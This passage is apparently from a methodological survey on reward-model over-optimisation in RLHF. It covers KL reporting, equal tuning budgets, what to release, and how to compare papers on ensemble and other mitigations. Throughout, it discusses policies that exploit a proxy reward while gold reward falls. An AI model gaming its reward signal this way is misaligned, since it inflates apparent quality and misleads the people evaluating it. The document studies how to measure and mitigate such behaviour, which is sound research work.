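| Generation | No end token | Score of −1 | Can reward or punish responses that run on |
| Evaluation | Gold score | GPT-3.5, published prompt, random order | Another judge can move the peak |

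Papers should report the number of comparisons separately from the number of passes over them. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The total count of training examples would be the same in both cases.

PPO's clipping limits each update, so it also slows the policy's movement away from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues observed that this indirect effect seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why. The same clipping parameter can affect many updates in one run and few in another, so it helps to report the fraction of updates clipped, as they did.

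**The KL coefficient** sets a penalty whose effective strength depends on the scale of the reward. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 at every model size, but the reward models' scores on validation comparisons had a standard deviation of 1.36 at 2.8B and 1.91 at 6.9B. Relative to that spread, the penalty per nat was about 40% larger at 2.8B than at 6.9B.

The report should also state where the KL penalty enters the calculation. Huang and colleagues subtracted it from the reward at each token, so it also passed through the value function. A penalty in the loss acts directly on the policy's gradient, and the earlier result from Shah and colleagues shows that some KL estimators have no systematic effect when used this way.

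Some code adjusts the coefficient during training to keep the KL near a target, typically 4 to 8 nats according to the handbook. Such a run may never reach the decline, since OpenAI found that summarisation policies typically needed about 10 nats to reach it. A report on an adaptive run should give the target and the coefficient at each checkpoint.

**Responses with no end token** have no valid score, because the reward model learns to give one only at that token. In one of the reproduction's examples, the score is 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Huang and colleagues gave a score of −1 to responses that reached the length limit before ending, as they suspect OpenAI did.

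A score of −1 punishes an unfinished response only if finished responses score above −1. In two of their examples, a 6.9B reward model scores complete summaries from a 1B initial policy at −3.4 and −4.0. A policy training against that reward model would have scored higher on those prompts by never stopping. The experimenter should therefore report the initial policy's average score next to the penalty, and the share of responses that received the penalty at each checkpoint.

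A common coding shortcut can make responses without an end token more frequent. Many projects also use the end token as padding, which the training code ignores, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their trained policies learned to end their summaries.

**Reward normalisation during training** can change response length. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and had a lower win rate, but they did about as well as policies trained without it when summaries were of similar length. A reader who saw only the win rates might conclude that whitening lowers quality, so average response length belongs in the report too.

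Some details matter less. Padding prompts on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by about 0.0005, so it is enough to document details like this in the released code.

### What outsiders can rerun

Gao and colleagues disclose much less about their experiments. Their eight-row hyperparameter table gives both learning rates as multipliers without stating the base rates. It omits the sampling temperature and the treatment of responses without an end token, and does not make clear whether "timesteps per rollout", set to 256, is the length limit. To reproduce the experiments, an outsider would also need the GPT-3 policies, the 6B gold model and the InstructGPT prompts, none of which were released with the paper.

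Other groups can repeat Gao and colleagues' design with open models and test whether the same formulas fit, but they can't check the original coefficients. A different result would be hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how much such changes can matter, although its curve relates the outcome of reinforcement learning to the number of groups of attempts that contain a success, and is not an over-optimisation curve. The paper reports 910 training runs, mostly on very small models, under 13 recipes. The curve kept its slope in ten settings but became flatter with a different optimiser and steeper with a strong KL penalty.

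A joint fit could predict the result of a new recipe that lay between those already tested, such as one with a higher learning rate, but it failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes. The settings also interacted. Combining a KL penalty with a change to how the algorithm scaled its training signal gave about the same result as using neither. An experimenter who varies one setting at a time would miss this.

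Outsiders can do far more with the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, which released 36 models, one for each combination of three sizes, three training stages and four seeds, and training logs for nearly every one. A reader can sample new summaries, score them with another judge and recompute the KL. Repeating the win rates exactly still requires GPT-3.5, which OpenAI can change or withdraw. Plotting a gold-reward curve would also require responses from midway through training, which the final models can't generate.

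### Equal tuning budgets

A tuned mitigation will usually beat an untuned baseline, even if the mitigation does nothing. Suppose the mitigation has no effect, and the choice of learning rate and KL coefficient makes the final gold reward vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of nine settings is then 0.30 above the average setting, so the mitigation appears to add 0.30 if the baseline is run only once with typical settings.

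If only the new method is tuned, testing with new prompts and seeds won't remove its advantage. The selected settings really are better, but they would have been just as good for the baseline, so the baseline should be tuned as well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats tuning as part of the method and says that every algorithm should get a "comparable opportunity to perform well", which doesn't require identical settings.

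When equal tuning takes too much compute, the experimenter can tune the baseline more than the new method. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with supervised training on the model's own correct answers. It tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for the supervised baseline on each of three problem sets, 27 runs in total, but used only one GRPO recipe, taken with two changes from an earlier paper. A win for GRPO therefore can't come from an under-tuned baseline, but a loss could have meant either that GRPO was worse or that it needed more tuning. The borrowed recipe also benefits from any tuning done for the earlier paper.

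*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) discloses a similar imbalance. It tested a new algorithm with default settings that came from tuning PPO. The two algorithms performed about equally well, so the new one might do better with its own tuning. The paper also varied the KL coefficient for both algorithms and compared their rewards over a range of KLs, so the result did not depend on a single coefficient.

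Tuning the baseline in an over-optimisation experiment should cover at least the KL coefficient and the stopping point. Both are easy to change, and adjusting either can avoid much of the decline caused by over-optimisation. A mitigation that beats only PPO with no KL penalty and a fixed number of steps may be less useful than stopping earlier.

Mitigations often add a hyperparameter. A baseline tuned over three learning rates and three KL coefficients has nine combinations, and a mitigation that is also tuned over three strengths has 27. The experimenter can give the baseline 27 trials too by using a finer grid.

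If the tuning budgets are already unequal, the subset estimator for best-of-n gives a fair comparison. Suppose nine randomly chosen trials of a mitigation score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the best of three baseline trials scores 0.78. The mitigation's best trial scores 0.12 higher than the baseline's. But the average best score over all sets of three mitigation trials is 0.75, so with an equal budget the baseline is slightly ahead.

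### Reporting a search

The report should give the values tried for each setting, the number of trials per method, and the rule used to choose the final setting. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) does this well for a different kind of model. It lists four learning rates and four or five coefficients for each method. The selection rule, which was the same for every method, was to reject settings where the target reward dropped abruptly or kept falling, then choose the best setting whose reward rose stably over three seeds. Each chosen setting was then run with two more seeds.

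In an over-optimisation experiment, selecting hyperparameters by final proxy reward would favour the settings that exploit the proxy most effectively. Selecting by final gold reward would throw out runs where gold reward declines, and that decline is what the experiment is meant to measure. A better rule is to choose the setting with the highest average gold reward over a fixed range of KL, measured on prompts set aside for selection. The plots should still include the rejected settings, perhaps as faint lines.

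The winning configuration's score has the same upward bias as the score of a best checkpoint, so the final figures should come from new seeds and prompts. If a study uses three seeds for selection and then runs two more, only the last two are free of this bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the bias can reverse a conclusion, by checking whether a tuned system's reported gain over the default has the same sign as its true gain.

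An invented example of a full description takes four sentences:

"For each method we ran nine trials, one seed each, combining learning rates of 1×10⁻⁶, 3×10⁻⁶ and 10×10⁻⁶ with KL coefficients of 0, 0.02 and 0.05. We chose the setting with the highest average gold reward between 4 and 16 nats on 500 selection prompts. We then ran that setting with five new seeds and scored them on 1,000 other prompts. Before this search we did six PPO runs and two runs of our method to find workable ranges."

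The last sentence matters because informal early runs are tuning too.

### What to release

The most useful file to release is a log with one row per response, giving the prompt, reward model, seed, checkpoint, proxy score, gold score, log-probability under each policy, and length. It is also one of the smallest. The invented example below has three prompts and two checkpoints. Its proxy and gold scores share a scale that starts at zero, and a single log-ratio column replaces the two log-probabilities.

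| Prompt | Step | Proxy | Gold | Log-ratio (nats) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 | 40 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 500 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 4 | 45 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 8 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 9 | 53 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 13 | 53 |

Averaging the rows gives a gold reward of 1.0 at 4 nats and 0.6 at 10 nats. A reader can then work out the best score, final score, decline and peak location. The proxy–gold gap grows from 0.2 to 1.6. Readers can also see from the log, but not from any summary score, that prompt 3 accounts for the entire decline and that the other two responses are as good as before or slightly better.

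Seed and reward-model labels let readers run a nested bootstrap. With two responses per prompt from the initial policy, readers can also put the proxy and gold scores on one scale. Computing the normalised drop ratio also requires a log from the run that optimised the gold reward. For best-of-n, the log should contain the whole pool of responses, so readers can compute the curve at any n up to the pool size.

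Five seeds with 20 checkpoints each, 1,000 prompts and two responses per prompt make 200,000 rows, or 20 megabytes at 100 bytes per row. One checkpoint of a 7B policy takes about 14 gigabytes, 700 times as much. A company that can't release its models may still be able to publish the numbers.

Other materials allow checks that the log can't support:

- **The responses themselves** let readers score them with a different gold judge or look for repeated phrases.
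- **The proxy and gold reward models** let readers score new policies and test the models on new comparisons.
- **Policy checkpoints** let readers sample at another temperature or length limit, and recompute the KL with a better estimator. If space is short, the initial policy, the peak and the final checkpoint are the most useful.
- **The code and configuration files** settle questions that the paper leaves open, as they did for the reward model's initial weights.

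### What general checklists cover

NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, requires every submission to include a checklist that covers much of this. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each question and add a short justification. One question covers data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them. Another covers error bars, including which sources of variation they reflect and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Under the guidelines, authors should also report the compute used by each run and by the whole project, including failed experiments. A total far above the sum of the reported runs can reveal tuning that the paper does not describe.

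Older checklists are more specific about hyperparameter searches. *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) includes the range of hyperparameters, the selection method and the exact number of training and evaluation runs among the items to report. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) *Reproducibility Checklist* also includes the validation score behind each reported test score. A large difference between the two scores can be a sign that selection favoured a lucky run. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is based largely on earlier lists, including the NeurIPS one from 2021.

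The NeurIPS checklist has no question about whether each method had an equal tuning budget. Because it is a general form, it also has none about the definition of KL, the scale of the rewards, responses without an end token, or scores at intermediate checkpoints. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code and data but does not require it, and a justified "no" is generally acceptable. Authors could answer "yes" to every question that applies and still compare a tuned mitigation with a baseline that had one trial.

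## Comparing results across papers

A developer choosing a mitigation usually has to compare papers that used different policies, proxies and gold rewards. For example, six papers from 2022 to 2026 are hard to compare because they report results in different units and several omit necessary details.

### An audit of six papers

This section introduces two of the six papers. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduce the influence of any response that would switch between being reinforced and being discouraged if the reward model were slightly different. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and keep updating part of it during training. Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger wrote the paper on ensembles, *Reward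 Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

| Paper | Optimiser | Gold reward | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n, PPO | 6B reward model | Formulas fitted to curves |
| Coste and colleagues | Best-of-n, PPO | 7B AlpacaFarm reward model | Percentage gain in final gold reward |
| Wolf and colleagues | PPO, four rounds | 7B AlpacaFarm reward model | Gold-reward curves, last round against first |
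| Nguyen and colleagues | DPO and variants | 8B reward model for summaries; language-model judge for dialogue | Win rate |
| Ono and colleagues | Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm | Gold reward model | Win rate under the gold model |
| Huang, Xia and colleagues | RLOO and GRPO, also reinforcement learning | AlpacaEval 2 and a summarisation test | Gain in win rate over the same algorithm |

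AlpacaFarm is a public set of instructions and human preferences, released with a reward model trained on them. AlpacaEval 2 is an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's responses with fixed reference responses.

Even the name of a judge needs checking. Nguyen and colleagues label a results column "GPT-4", but they state in their appendix that the judge for all evaluations was gpt-4o-mini, a smaller model.

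The next table covers the details behind the gold-reward curves in four of the papers.

| | Gao | Coste | Wolf | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | Gold and proxy against KL | Gold and proxy against KL | Gold and proxy against KL | Gold win rate against d |
| KL estimator for trained policies | Not stated | k2 | Not stated | Cites k3, prints a different formula |
| Range of KL | Best-of-n to 10 nats; PPO on plots only | Best-of-n to 8.4 nats; PPO plots cut at 150 | Past 200 nats | About 30 nats for the paper's own method; others on plots only |
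| Seeds | "Multiple" for some points, number not stated | Three for the main PPO plot, one for most others | Eight, or four for one setting | Three |
| Hyperparameters | Table without base learning rates | Tables for each stage | Tables for each stage | Main training and sampling settings |
| Code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Public link |

The KL estimator affects comparisons more than anything else in this table. Gao et al. and Coste et al. both use the standard formula for best-of-n. For PPO, Coste et al. use k2, which averages half the squared log-ratio. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so if they applied k2 to whole responses, the true KL is at most √(2 × k2 estimate). They cut their PPO plots at an estimate of 150, which would then correspond to a true KL of at most about 17 nats.

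If their code instead applied k2 to each token and summed the results, the estimate could be much closer to the true KL. It isn't clear from the printed formula which they did. They warn that their PPO and best-of-n scales differ, partly because of how KL was calculated.

The cut-off can also mislead. In Wolf and colleagues' first round of training, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. A reader who compared their plot with one that stops at 150 might conclude that only their experiment had a collapse. Coste and colleagues avoid this for single reward models by including an uncut plot in an appendix.

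### A disagreement about KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward at any given KL. Coste and colleagues reported that combining reward-model ensembles with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. KL penalties therefore seem to achieve little in the first study but to remove the over-optimisation that ensembles leave in the second.

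**The ensemble experiment** trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different seeds. It combined their scores in three ways:

- **Mean optimisation** uses the average of the five scores.
- **Worst-case optimisation** uses the lowest.
- **Uncertainty-weighted optimisation** uses the average minus a multiple of the variance, with a multiple of 0.5 in the main results.

Suppose the five reward models give one response scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all give a second response 1.3. The first response has the higher average, 1.4, because one model badly overrates it. Its worst-case score is 0.9 and its uncertainty-weighted score is 1.08, so both methods rank the second response higher.

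Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods reduced over-optimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended with a much lower gold reward.

| | Gao and colleagues | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.2B, GPT-3 family | 1.4B, Pythia family |
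| Proxy | One 1.2B reward model | 44M reward models, singly or in fives |
| Gold reward model | 6B | 7B |
| Wrong preference labels | None | None or 25% |
| Differences between runs | KL coefficient | KL coefficient and how scores are combined |
| Comparison | Gold reward at equal KL | Gold reward after 3,000 steps, and whether it had fallen |

Several of these differences would make over-optimisation worse in the ensemble experiment. Its gold model is about 160 times the size of the proxy, compared with 5 times for Gao and colleagues, and in the noisy runs a quarter of the proxy's training labels are wrong. A mitigation has more over-optimisation to prevent there, so its benefit will probably look larger.

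The two claims do not conflict. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and tested whether a penalty moves the gold-reward curve. Coste and colleagues changed the proxy, which can move the curve, and then looked at where training ended. If an ensemble makes the curve flatter, a penalty that merely stops the policy on the flat part, as early stopping would, will prevent a decline with almost no loss of gold reward.

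The penalty's large reduction in performance for single reward models is also consistent with it acting like early stopping. Coste and colleagues averaged the results of five single reward models, which did not all over-optimise equally. In one best-of-n experiment, the reward model with the highest validation loss didn't over-optimise at all, while others did. Suppose gold reward follows the best-of-n formula and peaks at 1.0 for two reward models, at d = 2 for one and d = 4 for the other. A penalty strong enough to stop both policies at d = 2 prevents any decline, but the second policy reaches a gold reward of only 0.75.

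The twentyfold difference in coefficients needs a separate explanation. A difference in reward scale explains at most part of it. Averaging five scores reduces their spread, which makes the same coefficient stronger relative to the reward. But if each score were the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance as the true reward, averaging would make the coefficient only about 29% stronger.

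A more likely reason is that the ensemble's reward stops rising sooner. A KL penalty stops the policy roughly where another nat of KL divergence adds less reward than the penalty coefficient. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores remove much of the extra reward for responses on which the models disagree, so even a small penalty can outweigh the remaining gain. In Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels, the variance between the five models rose about 2.5-fold during training with the mean method, but only by about 20% with the uncertainty-weighted one.

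Two choices in the ensemble paper make its result look stronger than it is. In the main PPO plot, each method uses the KL coefficient that gave it the best final gold reward. This treats the methods equally, but it favours runs that stop near their peak. The paper also extends training to 10,000 steps, finds that the ensembles' gold reward holds steady, and concludes that they remove the need for early stopping. But those runs included the KL penalty, which can make KL level off, so the extra steps may not have moved the policy any further from the initial policy.

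The ensembles also shared a pretrained model, which limits the variety of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. A claim of "no decline in these runs" is therefore better supported than a general claim that ensembles prevent over-optimisation.

An experiment with four conditions would test the remaining question directly:

| | No KL penalty | Coefficient of 0.01 |
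|---|---|---|
| One reward model | Curve 1 | Curve 2 |
| Ensemble | Curve 3 | Curve 4 |

All four curves need the same initial policy and gold reward, and the comparison needs several ensembles and several single models. If the penalty only stops training early, curves 1 and 2 will coincide over the KL range they share, as will curves 3 and 4. The results would conflict with those of Gao and colleagues only if curve 4 lay above curve 3 at the same KL, and even then the difference might only reflect different hyperparameters.

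The ensemble paper plots runs with and without the penalty, but they are hard to overlay because its KL axis uses the k2 estimate, which depends on the variance of the log-ratios as well as their mean. If the log-ratios are computed over whole responses, two policies that both have a true KL of 10 nats, but log-ratio standard deviations of 3 and 8, would have k2 estimates of 54.5 and 82. Curves that coincide when plotted against true KL could therefore appear separate when plotted against k2.

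### What carries over between papers

The shape of the curve is the result that carries over best between papers. Coste and colleagues used open models and a different gold reward to repeat parts of Gao and colleagues' work, and found similar trends as they varied the proxy's size and training data.

The shapes of curves from two experiments can be compared only over the range that both cover. Coste and colleagues found it hard to observe a decline under best-of-n sampling with clean labels, even with n as high as 12,500, so they added wrong labels to make it visible.

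A ranking of methods is informative when one paper tests them all in the same set-up. Ono and colleagues compared their method with uncertainty-weighted ensembles and three other baselines, and theirs had the highest gold win rate in most settings. This is much better evidence of how the methods rank than a comparison of their win rate with one from the original ensemble paper.

The ranking of methods can change with the task and the judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested χ-PO, a version of DPO with an added chi-squared penalty. Its win rate was lower than plain DPO's on a dialogue dataset (67.2% vs. 71.1%) but higher on AlpacaEval 2 (6.85% vs. 5.81%). So if one paper finds that A beats B and another finds that B beats C, it doesn't follow that A beats C.

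A later paper's summary of how methods ranked also needs checking against the original. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models gave no significant gain over using the latest one, and they call this consistent with Coste and colleagues' ensemble paper. But Coste and colleagues report that ensembles almost always helped. With 25% wrong labels, their averaging method won 57.8% of best-of-n comparisons against single 44M models, though only 50.8% of PPO comparisons with the smallest proxies. The ensembles also differ, because Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds, each trained on different data.

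The normalised drop ratio measures the gain in gold reward from optimising a proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimising the gold reward directly, which removes the unit of reward. Suppose that, at the same n, optimising a proxy raises gold reward by 0.6 in one paper and by 1.5 in another. If optimising the gold reward directly raises it by 1.0 and 3.0, the ratios are 0.60 and 0.50, so the first proxy captured a larger share of the possible gain.

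None of the four papers with curves reports this ratio. Coste and colleagues could have calculated it for best-of-n without another run, because they gave every response in the pool a gold score.

### What does not carry over

Raw reward has an arbitrary zero and unit, and percentage gains still depend on where zero is. If a mitigation raises gold reward from 0.4 to 0.7, the gain is 75%, but adding 1 to every score would make it 21%. Coste and colleagues report a gain of about 75% for best-of-n ensembles with noisy labels, but the ensemble policies won only about 58% of comparisons against policies using single reward models. The win rate is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a zero point.

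**Win rates** depend on both the judge and the opponent. On Reddit summaries, the best setting tested by Nguyen and colleagues won about 92% of comparisons, with a reward model as the judge and the summaries that model had preferred in the training data as the opponent. The best 6.9B policy in the PPO reproduction by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues won nearly 80%, with GPT-3.5 as the judge and summaries written by people as the opponent. The 12-point difference therefore can't show which training method is better.

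Gains in win rate are also hard to compare across papers. Huang, Xia and colleagues report that their method adds 5.2% to 8.0% to the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the algorithm they build on. All five methods tested by Nguyen and colleagues have total win rates of only 3.7% to 6.9% on that benchmark. A reader could attribute the difference to the methods only if both papers had used the same initial policy and training data. Huang, Xia and colleagues' gain is also smaller, at 2.9% to 6.1%, when the benchmark controls for response length.

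KL values aren't comparable between PPO and best-of-n, or between PPO papers that use different KL estimators. Training step counts are no safer to compare. Coste and colleagues increased training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps for their 1.3B proxy reward models, because the policy moved more slowly against larger reward models.

**The location of the peak** depends on the gold reward. Suppose the gold reward under best-of-n is d(1 − 0.25d), which peaks at 4 nats, or an n of about 150. Another gold model gives the same scores plus 0.2d, because it slightly favours the longer answers that optimisation produces. Its peak is at 5.8 nats, or an n of about 860. The responses are identical, but the n at the peak is almost six times as large under the second gold model.

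**Model sizes** can also be misleading. Coste and colleagues' 44M proxies start from the same Pythia model as Wolf and colleagues' smaller proxies, which are labelled 70M. Only the 70M figure includes the output layer that predicts words.

### Shared anchors

An anchor is a part of the experiment that several papers keep the same, so that their results have a common reference point.

**A best-of-n baseline** needs no policy training, and n measures its optimisation strength exactly. Researchers can report a PPO result as the n at which best-of-n reaches the same gold reward with the same proxy and initial policy. Suppose PPO peaks at a gold reward of 0.8 in one paper and 2.1 in another, and best-of-n reaches those scores at n = 64 and n = 16. Matching the first PPO run takes four times as many samples, despite its lower raw score. This comparison needs neither a common reward scale nor a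 KL estimator.

PPO sometimes peaks higher than best-of-n can reach, as Gao and colleagues found. The report can then give PPO's peak gain as a multiple of the best-of-n peak gain, both measured from the initial policy. The best-of-n baseline need not take much compute. Coste and colleagues spent about 700 GPU hours generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. At the same rate, 1,000 responses per prompt would take about 56 GPU hours and be enough for a reliable curve up to an n of a few hundred.

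A public gold reward model puts gold scores from different papers on one scale, as long as the papers use the same prompts and length limit and don't rescale the scores differently. The AlpacaFarm model partly does this for the papers by Coste and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues, which also share a source of prompts, a base model for some proxies, a limit of 256 new tokens and most PPO settings.

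The results of Wolf and colleagues still aren't directly comparable with those of Coste and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues use a 410M policy instead of a 1.4B one, train for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000, and set the KL coefficient to 0.0001. They also collect preferences on only 1,000 instructions per round, while Coste and colleagues use 46,000 in total. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the collapse in the first round may have more to do with the small dataset than with PPO. The shared gold model rules out a difference in gold models as an explanation and leaves a short list of others to test.

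If everyone uses the same gold model, mitigations may become adapted to its errors, so it is still worth scoring a few checkpoints with a second gold model.

When papers use the same initial policy, they share a zero point for the gold reward and a reference point for KL, and their best-of-n samples come from the same distribution of responses. Wolf and colleagues justify their smaller 410M policy partly by citing Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size did not affect the shape of the curve. But Gao and colleagues tested only 1.2B and 6B policies, so the finding may not extend to a policy that small.

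A group that can't use another paper's initial policy in its main experiment can still run a smaller comparison with that paper's policy, proxy and gold model. Reproducing the published baseline first would show whether the two implementations agree. Until the group has confirmed that they do, a higher score for a new mitigation isn't good evidence that the mitigation caused the improvement.
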